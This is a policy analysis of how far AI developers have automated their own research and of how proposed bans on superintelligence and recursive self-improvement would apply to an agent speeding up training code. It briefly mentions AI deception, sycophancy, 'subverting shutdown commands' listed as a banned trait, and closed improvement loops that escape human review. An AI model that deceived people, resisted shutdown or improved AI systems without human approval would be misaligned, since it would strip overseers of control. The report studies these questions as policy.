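On 10 September 2026, four days after OpenAI announced its research intern, 35 Chinese researchers posted the paper *The Last AI Built by Humans*. They include researchers at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) summarises their five levels of recursive self-improvement. At Level 1, AI carries out upgrades that people have designed. At Level 2, it also finds its own weak spots and decides how to fix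 them. At Levels 3 and 4, it controls what it learns next and how it adapts after release, and at Level 5 it can redesign the improvement process itself.

The researchers sorted 491 existing papers into these levels. About three-quarters were at Levels 1 and 2, and about 29 (5.9%) were at Level 5. The Level 5 figure is less alarming than it sounds, because even a small experimental agent that rewrites its own method of improvement can count, and nobody has worked out how to sustain the gains from one generation of models to the next. The researchers think coding is the clearest route because software tests give quick feedback, whereas robotics, science and medicine are slower and more expensive to test.

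At Level 5, people may still set the objectives, protect the tests from tampering, control access to resources and veto releases, so a Level 5 system could count as a supervised researcher rather than a fully closed loop. The Rundown AI adds that the levels describe who controls the improvement process, not how fast or how much the system improves.

The paper was written partly for economic reasons. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, the researchers explored whether self-improvement could help with the rising financial costs and computing needs of advanced models. Chinese developers have an extra reason to economize on computing, because American export controls limit their access to the best chips.

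The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, a Chinese research organisation, has released AscendGYM, a benchmark for AI that writes kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips. Kernels are small programs that perform basic calculations on a chip. The benchmark can serve as the scoring step in a loop like AlphaEvolve's. Clark wrote in *Import AI 482* that it would help China "do its own form of RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Clark works for an American competitor, but a tool for getting more out of Huawei's chips would clearly be useful to Chinese laboratories.

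There is less evidence about what Chinese companies intend. Parekh (2026), in *AI: RSI Joins the AI Roadmap to ‘Super Intelligence’*, names the Chinese developer Z.ai alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the race to build AI that improves AI. The roadmap is a research agenda and does not represent the positions of its authors' employers, much less those of the Chinese government. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, has rejected warnings about AI aimed at China while calling for cooperation on governing it.

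### Why a ban on three companies would miss much of this

If a law barred OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind from using AI to improve AI, Dean and his colleagues could continue at Discovery Loop with Alphabet's money and computing power, and Google might benefit from what they found. Other researchers could leave for similar companies. If the law instead covered any developer above a certain revenue or size of training run, a start-up might stay under the limit for years while developing methods that a larger company could later use.

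Start-ups need chips, so a law that also covered the suppliers of computing power could reach many of them. Conitzer asked an ordinary AI product to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so after one prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tried several with some success. The model was still poor, mainly because it was so small. The procedure is now easy to start, but frontier-scale computing power remains hard to get, and Discovery Loop will get its supply from Google.

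It would not reach Chinese laboratories that run on Huawei's chips. Stopping them would take an agreement with China or a Chinese law. Without either, the American companies would argue that a ban gives their lead to a rival. The published evidence shows that serious researchers in China support the idea of an automated AI researcher, but it doesn't show that Chinese developers are close to building one.

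Among the main statements so far, OpenAI's is still the only target with a date:

| Developer | Statement | Kind | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Dated target | October 2025 |
| Anthropic (Amodei) | AI may build its next generation in one to two years | Forecast | January 2026 |
| Anthropic (Clark) | Odds above 60% of AI research without people by the end of 2028 | Forecast | May 2026 |
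| Anthropic | AI will probably do most AI development, with people setting the direction | Forecast | June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude leads 26% of model research and development | Present practice | September 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | AlphaEvolve makes Google's infrastructure more efficient | Present practice | 2026 |
| Recursive Superintelligence | AI that improves its own code is the path to superintelligence | Reason given to investors | 2026 |
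| Discovery Loop | Automated experiments, first on its own AI architectures | Undated plan, announced while raising money | August 2026 |

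## How much of AI research is already automated?

AI now writes most of the new code at Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI's agents work about three times as many hours as its researchers. People at all three companies still make most of the decisions about what to study. The effect on the overall pace of AI progress is much less certain. Published estimates range from no significant change at Google to roughly a doubling at Anthropic.

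Experts who agree that AI companies use these tools heavily still disagree about what that means. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on an expert workshop, found that some observers see present use as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. The same percentage can support either view, so it matters how each company calculated its figures.

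### OpenAI's agent-workdays

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent runtime, so this equals 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. The total includes agents running in parallel and subagents started by other agents. Before June, total agent runtime was below total human working time.

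Runtime measures effort, so six hours an agent spends on a dead end count as much as six hours spent fixing a serious bug. If a researcher sets four agents on one problem and keeps the best answer, the total includes the time of all four. Runtime could also understate what agents contribute, since an agent may do in ten minutes what would take a person all day. It is good evidence that researchers rely on agents, but nobody can convert it into the share of research that agents do.

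OpenAI also measured how much its researchers use agents, valued at the prices it charges outside customers. The median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, that would be about $150,000 and $1.75 million. Adoption is therefore very uneven among OpenAI's researchers, a term the company uses for everyone in its research organisation, including managers and infrastructure engineers.

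OpenAI sorted the agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases of AI R&D. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and has grown since. Technical help and monitoring of training runs have also grown noticeably. High-level planning is still a "minimal fraction" of the output. But this method counts tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces. Planning would look small by this measure even if agents did a good deal of it, because code for an experiment may run to thousands of lines while a decision to abandon the experiment takes one. OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue is better evidence that agents do little planning.

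OpenAI's internal technical support provides more modest evidence of automation. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead. These declines would be hard to inflate because nobody was trying to improve the numbers.

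OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, including on harder tasks, meaning those estimated to take a person longer. But a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. That could mean giving a one-line hint or rescuing an agent that was failing. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed many open-ended tasks, where agents might do worse. These results fit OpenAI's definition of an intern, which works under human direction.

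### Anthropic's code

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The company considers 80% conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and other software generated some of the remaining code.

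Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In March, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Neither figure measures whether the extra output made the next model better.

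Some of the extra work would never have been done without AI. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were valuable, but they did not save Anthropic four years of labour, because it would hardly have assigned an engineer to the job for that long.

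The share of research that Claude "leads" is much smaller than its share of the code. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) puts it at 26% in September. Anthropic's definition of leading a task is close to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale. The 26% is probably the most informative single number any developer has published, but its significance depends heavily on how Anthropic counts tasks, since ten debugging jobs can matter less than one decision about what to train.

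### Research with a score attached

Claude does best when someone has set the goal and a computer can check the result. With each release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average, and in April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

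The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, as Anthropic acknowledges. Engineers have already spent years making real training code more efficient, so the result doesn't show that Claude can train a frontier model 52 times faster. It is more useful to compare models on the same task, where Claude went from slightly below the human mark to far above it in eleven months.

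Anthropic gave the agents more freedom in a second experiment, which tested whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. This is a small version of the problem people would face in supervising AI smarter than themselves. Each method was measured by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's score alone and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80, a method that scored 70 would have recovered half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the actual gap in about a week, while a group of Claude agents recovered 97%.

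The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. They worked a combined 800 hours, about ten times what two people would work in an ordinary week. The computing cost $18,000, or about $22 an hour. This was real research, but the goal was unusually clear, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The winning method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

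Anthropic's agents have since repeated this success on a wider set of problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had the agents reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, but people had already identified the failures and knew how to measure them.

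### Choosing what to try next

Much of a researcher's skill lies in judging which idea to work on next. Anthropic tested a small part of this skill using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models each session up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

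Anthropic had picked moments when the human choice was poor, so even an ordinary suggestion had a good chance of beating it. In the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If those two rates held generally, about two-thirds of the researchers' decisions would have to be poor for a model to match them overall, and the real share is presumably lower. The rise from 51% to 64% is still a sign of improvement, because every model faced the same moments.

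Models have done worse at comparing whole research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave them 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with expert labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, luck could easily move a score by five points. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

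Some evidence points the other way. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because benchmark scores show which idea did better, so a model can learn from thousands of past cases. No such record exists for whether a safety proposal was worth pursuing, and even experts often disagree.

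This is a serious weakness in an automated researcher, but it might not last. Anthropic suspects that models will eventually acquire research taste, as they did the ability to explain jokes. The November rerun is evidence against the idea that taste comes with general ability. That evidence would be weaker if developers began training models directly on research decisions.

### Why output can outrun progress

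Suppose that AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, and the rest takes as long as before. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the untouched part still takes 1 − *p*, and the accelerated part now takes *p*/*s*. The speedup of the whole job is therefore:

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

By Amdahl's law, if AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole job takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, a speedup of about 3.6 times. If AI does 95% of the work ten times faster, the job takes 0.05 + 0.095 = 0.145 of the original time, a speedup of about 6.9 times.

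| Share of the work sped up | Speedup if that share goes 10 times faster | Speedup if that share takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

The last column shows why a company can produce huge amounts of code without a comparable increase in progress. Even if AI did 80% of the work instantly, the remaining 20% would limit the company to five times its old pace. Further increases in the AI's speed therefore help less and less, and the company gains much more by extending it to new kinds of work.

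The law also explains why researchers may feel busier. In the first example, the work that AI can't speed up grows from 20% of the total time to about 71%. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. At Anthropic, human code review is already a bottleneck, though Claude now does some of the reviewing. When the company tested an automated reviewer on past changes, the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website.

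Amdahl's law applies to a fixed workload, but researchers change their methods when one step becomes quick. If an experiment takes an hour to set up instead of a week, a researcher can try twenty ideas and worry less about picking the right one. This can partly make up for mediocre judgement, as long as there are enough chips to run the experiments.

AI developers often don't have enough chips to run all the experiments that coding agents could help them write. A test that needs a thousand chips for a week takes just as long whether a person or an agent wrote the code. The agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI's active experimenters each ran more experiments in August than in any month since its records began in January 2025. Use of its coding agent, Codex, rose over the same period, but the company's computing power also grew significantly, so OpenAI can't attribute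 the whole increase to the agents.

Both companies appear to have more ideas than they can test. Anthropic describes an explosion of new projects, far more than it can pursue. When OpenAI restricted work on one model in August, its researchers quickly found other uses for most of the chips. If ideas are plentiful, an AI system will add little by producing more of them, but it would be very valuable if it could tell which ones are worth the computing time. The models in *TASTE* did badly at that kind of judgement.

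### Has progress itself sped up?

The most direct estimate comes from METR, which assessed how much Anthropic's research had accelerated, at the company's request, and published the result in November. According to Salvaggio, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty". On the simplest reading, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast as before, and other causes account for the rest of the doubling.

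An eightfold increase in code could easily produce a gain of that size. If writing code used to be half the work and now goes eight times faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of about 1.8. The half is illustrative, because Anthropic has not published the real share. METR's estimate is also hard for others to check, because Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors. Anthropic had commissioned the assessment and decided what the public could see of it when it was about to sell shares. METR's independence is some reason to trust the estimate, but outsiders cannot verify its central step.

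Public benchmarks also suggest that progress has sped up. The length of software tasks that the best models can complete with a 50% success rate used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. But METR (2026) cautioned in July that attributing such gains to AI requires separate estimates of how much human researchers and additional computing power contributed. It also called acceleration a lagging measure, because the speedup becomes visible only once the improvements are in a finished model.

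Google reached a different conclusion about its own work in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for a model it released in October: "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that some components are becoming automated while people remain involved. The share of Google's new code written by AI nevertheless tripled, from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% in 2026, with human developers reviewing the results, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. These figures cover the whole of Google, where most engineers don't work on AI models.

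A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, seemed to contradict the safety report. In comments to the Financial Times, he credited progress in recursive self-improvement for the laboratory's recent gains and faster model releases, according to *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026).

Both statements can be true. AI may have contributed a good part of Google's recent improvements without raising the overall pace, if other improvements were becoming harder to find. A company can also release models more often by dividing the same progress into smaller steps. And a gain that began in the autumn might not have shown up in a report finished by October. The statements would conflict only if Kavukcuoglu meant that AI had already made Google's research as a whole much faster by then, and his reported words don't necessarily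 mean that.

An executive competing with OpenAI and Anthropic also has reason to talk up self-improvement, while a company has reason not to report rapid acceleration in a safety report, because that finding could oblige it to add safeguards. The safety report deserves more weight on speed because it addresses speed directly.

A steady pace would not prove that self-improvement is harmless, however. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, modelled when small gains from AI research begin to feed on themselves. The result is a "reproduction number", much like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

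*R* = *χa* / *σ*

*a* is how much a more capable AI raises the productivity of later research, *χ* is the fraction of that benefit that survives review, testing and integration into the next model, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains grow if *R* is above 1 and fade if it is below 1, the same threshold as for the *r* of Chan, Winter and colleagues. Suppose *a* is 1.5 and *σ* is 1. If half the benefit survives, *R* is 0.75 and the gains fade. If a company clears its review backlog and 80% survives, *R* rises to 1.2 and the gains grow, even though the AI is no better.

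In this model, a company can cross the threshold well before anyone notices, because growth just above 1 is slow at first and each gain must wait for the next AI model. A company can also progress very fast while staying below 1, by hiring more people and buying more chips. So neither Google's finding nor METR's estimate shows whether AI progress has become self-sustaining. Burtsev also shows that several laboratories could each be below 1 while the field is above it, if they learn enough from one another, and a company that measured only its own research would miss this. The model is theoretical, and nobody has yet measured its terms at a frontier developer.

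### Where current practice falls

On the scale of assistant, intern, researcher and closed loop, the large developers are mostly at the intern stage. The answer varies by phase of research:

| Phase | Typical degree now | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Assistant | Planning is a minimal fraction of agents' output at OpenAI, and models do poorly on *TASTE* |
| Design | Assistant, with some projects at researcher level | Claude agents designed every experiment in the weak-supervision project |
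| Build | Intern | Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's merged code |
| Run | Intern | OpenAI's researchers increasingly have agents monitor runs and fix failures |
| Analyse | Between assistant and intern | Claude traces obscure faults, but its next steps seldom beat a good researcher's |
| Communicate | Unclear | Use is growing at OpenAI, but there is little evidence on quality |

The weak-supervision project reached the researcher degree, in which people still choose the goal. It shows that such a system is possible on a well-chosen problem, but not that Anthropic can hand over an ordinary research project, where the scoring rules are often the hardest part to get right. None of the three companies has reported a closed loop.

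### Better ways to measure it

Most published figures are the ones that were easiest to collect. Chan and colleagues argue that benchmarks are a poor substitute for data from inside AI companies, because benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and leave out the practical difficulties of real work. They propose more than a dozen measures and recommend using them together, since each one misses something.

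Several measurements would fill the gaps in the companies' reports. Records of how researchers spend their time would give a rough value for *p* in Amdahl's law. Randomised trials that assign some tasks to people with AI and others to people without it would replace guesses like the fourfold estimate in Anthropic's poll. Companies could also count how often AI makes or shapes high-stakes decisions, which would show whether people are handing the "decide" phase over to AI. Chan and colleagues would consider it a serious warning if that count and the number of faults in AI-produced work rose together.

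Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so they suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry totals. Outsiders can already use public sources to estimate a few of the measures, such as how many researchers a company employs and how it divides its computing power.

Good measurements alone would not settle how much automation is too much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic reports on productivity, AI's role in development and its own ability to oversee its agents, but has proposed no level at which these figures would trigger limits. Claude's 26% share of Anthropic's model research could currently double without crossing any limit tied to that figure. Counting the faults that reviewers missed doesn't solve the problem either, because the count comes after the damage. The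 paper favours having companies commit in advance to continue development only if the people responsible can show that they understand what they are building.

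## Which parts of the plans would the proposed bans stop?

The proposals to ban advanced AI differ so much that the same few days of work by an AI agent would be legal under one and a crime under another. The most widely signed proposal would stop almost none of the AI research that AI systems do now. A bill that two members of Congress introduced in September 2026 might outlaw the systems themselves. What each would ban depends on a word or two in its text.

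A company might tell an agent to speed up the program that trains its models. The agent would spend three days rewriting parts of the program, timing each version and discarding those that fail the tests. An engineer would then review and approve the result, and the company would train its next model with the faster program. This is ordinary work for what OpenAI calls a research intern, because a person chooses the task and the agent only carries it out.

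A second version of the case is the same except that nobody reviews the result. The new program passes its automatic tests and goes straight into the next training run.

### Bans on the finished system

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of powerful technologies, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, reprinted the text in its newsletter.

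The Statement would allow the three-day job, whether or not anyone reviews the result, because it would prohibit only the development of superintelligence. An agent that makes a training program faster is not superintelligent, and neither, presumably, is the next model. The Statement puts no limit on how a company makes its models, so it would permit assistants, interns and automated researchers. It would even permit a closed loop until the loop was about to produce a superintelligence. A company might have trouble recognising that point, especially if its staff no longer followed the work closely.

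The word "development" could extend the ban somewhat, because a company that sets out to build superintelligence is arguably developing it from the first day. Recursive Superintelligence, the start-up whose stated goal is "safe, self-improving superintelligence", would have a hard time arguing that the ban allows the three-day job, while a company doing the same work to save money on training would not. If enforced that way, the ban might mainly lead companies to change their stated goals.

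The Statement doesn't mention fully autonomous AI research, but FLI's president, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, told the Associated Press in an article carried by Fortune that moving toward it was "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". Critics, including the policy analyst Dean Ball, complained that the Statement gave no details of how to carry out a moratorium. The blogger Scott Alexander and others answered that statements of consensus encourage people to work out the details. That is a fair defence of a one-sentence petition, but a company could sincerely support this one and still go on automating its research.

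Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would ban building or deploying AI that meets either of its two definitions of artificial superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) summarises both. The first covers AI that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work. The second covers AI that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power.

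An earlier version of the first definition was broader. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued on 3 September, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. That wording arguably described the best models already on sale. The later definition is closer to what most people mean by superintelligence.

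Besides these definitions, the bill contains restrictions on the abilities of less capable systems. Without those restrictions, it would treat the three-day job just as the Statement does.

### A ban with an exception for human approval

At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Chinese and Western scientists agreed on several red lines, or limits that AI should never cross. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) quotes one of them: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". The scientists' full wording calls for human "approval and assistance". It also covers an AI system that creates new systems of similar or greater ability, so a company could not escape the rule by arguing that its agent had improved the next model rather than itself.

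Whether the job is lawful depends on what counts as "approval", and the red line does not specify whether a person has to approve the project or the finished change. If the engineer approves the result, the job is lawful. People have also assisted, by setting the task and running the training. If nobody reviews the result, the job is probably unlawful, but somebody at the company told the agent three days earlier to speed up the program, and that instruction looks a lot like explicit human approval.

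The rule would allow a company to use AI assistants or interns in the usual way. It would also allow an automated researcher to choose its own experiments and run them for months, as long as a person approved the output. The clearest violation would be a closed loop with no human involvement.

Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, most of them from frontier developers and universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the group was split on whether regulatory red lines were a good idea. Almost all favoured measures to make companies' work more transparent. These numbers are a poor guide to opinion in the field, because the sample was small and 182 people had been invited.

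One interviewee, a professor, predicted that once AI could run complete research cycles, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try to remove people "by all means". If that is right, a company would have a strong incentive to make the required approval as quick as possible.

### Bans on the work itself

Some campaigners would leave out the exception. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the London-based campaign group ControlAI, called for a prohibition on AIs that improve AIs. A flat rule of that kind would make both versions of the three-day job unlawful, because in both the agent improves an AI. The engineer's approval would make no difference, because it comes after the agent has made the improvement.

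A flat ban could also cover much simpler tools, because even an assistant that drafts one function for a training program has helped to improve an AI. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people had "for years" been using one generation of models to help create the next. If a flat ban were read literally, every frontier developer would have violated it some time ago.

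The drafters would need to define "AI" as well as "improve". Developers have long used automatic searches to find good settings for a training run, and compilers (programs that translate code into instructions for a chip) routinely make that code faster. Few people would call either one recursive self-improvement. AlphaEvolve is a harder case because it combines a language model with automatic search.

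ControlAI has also campaigned for bans on superintelligent AI itself. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported on an effort to ban it in Britain and said ControlAI was working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans. A legislator can support such a ban without deciding what to do about coding assistants.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, has drafted a treaty that would go further than a flat rule about AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the size of training runs and prohibit research toward superintelligence.

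This draft covers research whether a person or an AI does it. A faster training program could let a company get a more capable model out of the same chips, so the three-day job is probably unlawful with or without a review. The same would be true if the engineer had spent three weeks making the improvement by hand, so the four degrees of automation make no difference to the outcome. This is consistent with MIRI's view that superintelligence would be dangerous whoever built it, since a ban on AI-run research alone would leave people free to build it more slowly.

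Scher believes that the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but concedes that the political will for it doesn't exist.

### A ban on what a system can do

The Sanders-Casar bill directly covers automated research. The first announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders on 3 September, gave "subverting shutdown commands" as an example of a forbidden ability but did not mention an ability to do AI research. The bill introduced three weeks later lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence.

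The superintelligence bill proposed by Sanders and Casar would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six traits, and deployment includes a company's internal use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first trait: "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others are the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, but it bases its argument on the bill's text.

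The ban depends on the agent's "capacity". If the agent has the forbidden capacity, the company breaks the law by possessing it, even before the three days begin and even if the job never happens. The engineer's approval makes no difference. The company also couldn't comply by keeping the agent out of its own research and selling it only for other uses, because the same model would have the forbidden capacity whether it was speeding up training code or answering customers' emails.

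Whether today's agents have that capacity depends on how a court reads the rest of the phrase. If "automate" refers to the whole process of AI research, from choosing ideas to analysing results, the ban would cover an automated researcher and a closed loop but not an intern. If it refers to doing any substantial part of the process without a person, three days of unaided work on a training program would be enough to show that capacity.

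Reason prefers the broad reading because "greatly" limits only "accelerate". The sponsors seem to agree, since their press release says today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". A court might not give a press release much weight, but the broad reading is at least a serious possibility, and the three-day job would probably be unlawful under the bill.

"Greatly accelerate" is no easier to apply. METR found that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress, whereas Google found no significant acceleration in its own progress. A court relying on those findings might decide that Claude has the forbidden capacity and Gemini does not, even if the two models were about equally good at research and the difference came from how each company works.

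The bill's ban on internal use is important because a law that applied only to publicly released models would miss systems kept for internal use. Seventeen of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best coding and research systems to themselves.

#### The pause, the new department and the penalties

The bill would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations (single arithmetic steps). By common estimates, OpenAI passed that threshold in 2023 with GPT-4, so the pause would cover every frontier model. Stan reports that the pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. In the example, the company could not train its next frontier model during the pause, even if no AI had worked on the code.

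The agent's work could bring a smaller model below the pause's limit on training operations. Suppose a model needs 1.6 × 10^25 operations to train. If the agent gets the chips to do the same arithmetic in half the time, the count doesn't change and the pause still applies. If the agent finds a method that produces an equally capable model with half the arithmetic, the count falls to 0.8 × 10^25 and the pause no longer applies. Limits on operations therefore become weaker as training methods improve, which is one reason Scher warns that new development methods could make MIRI's treaty less effective.

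After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would have to submit its plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

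Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years in some cases, according to an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Under the September summary, companies could also face the "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution. Reason points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In ordinary criminal law, a person is reckless if they know of a serious risk and ignore it. A developer that had published figures on how much of its research AI does would find it hard to plead ignorance, so some developers might publish less.

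The bill is S. 5493 in the Senate, and its full text is public. As of late November, it had not moved past introduction. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, which is very unlikely under Republican control.

#### Bills still to come

Casar has since proposed a narrower bill. In November he posted "Ban RSI" on X, and he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (RSI) would be an important priority in the next Congress. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill. According to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. The skinny bill would need a definition because the companies disagree about what the term means.

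Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has planned a Human Control Over AI Act. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and would add criminal penalties. Whether the ban would cover the three-day job depends mainly on whether "self-improving" includes an agent that improves the next model under a person's direction.

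A different proposal concerns how Congress should decide. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urges Congress in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* to set up a committee of both chambers to deal with the danger of automated AI research.

### The same job under each proposal

| Proposal | An engineer approves the result | Nobody reviews the result | What decides it | Degrees of automation it would stop |
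|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Lawful | Lawful | "Superintelligence" | None, unless the system being built is superintelligent |
| Beijing red line | Lawful | Probably unlawful | "Approval" | Closed loop, and any lower degree where nobody approves |
| Flat ban on AIs improving AIs | Unlawful | Unlawful | "Improve" | Intern and above, and perhaps assistant |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful | "Research" | All four, and the same research by people |
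| Sanders-Casar bill, list of precursors | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful | "Capacity" | Researcher and closed loop, and probably intern |
| Sanders-Casar bill, pause | Unlawful for a frontier model | Unlawful for a frontier model | 10^25 operations | All four, and training without AI help |

The Beijing red line is the only proposal under which removing the engineer changes whether a plan would be banned. Much of the worry about automated research is that people will stop checking the work, but under most of these proposals a company would gain no legal advantage from checking it carefully.

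### What a strict ban forbids and an approval rule permits

A flat ban would forbid work that developers do all day, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could comply by cancelling a single project. Their engineers would have to write training code by hand, roughly as they did before 2023, and avoid even other companies' AI coding tools.

An exception for human approval would avoid this disruption, but it would also permit OpenAI's goal for March 2028. OpenAI intends its automated AI researcher to work under "human supervision", and a supervisor who signs off on the results has given explicit approval. The system could choose every experiment, work for months and rewrite most of the training program without breaking the Beijing rule.

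Approval can also involve very different amounts of work. If an engineer at Anthropic had spent ten minutes checking each of the roughly 800 fixes that Claude made in April, the review would have taken about 133 hours, or more than three working weeks. An engineer who read a summary and approved them all together might have finished in an afternoon. Both would have given explicit approval, and a company in a hurry would prefer the faster review. Conitzer's worry about people who approve steps they no longer follow applies to a rule like this.

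The word "assistance" in the Beijing wording might make the rule stricter. If it means that a person must contribute something to the research that the AI system could not, signing a form is not enough, and OpenAI's automated researcher might break the rule. If buying the chips and starting the training run count as assistance, the word adds almost nothing to the rule.

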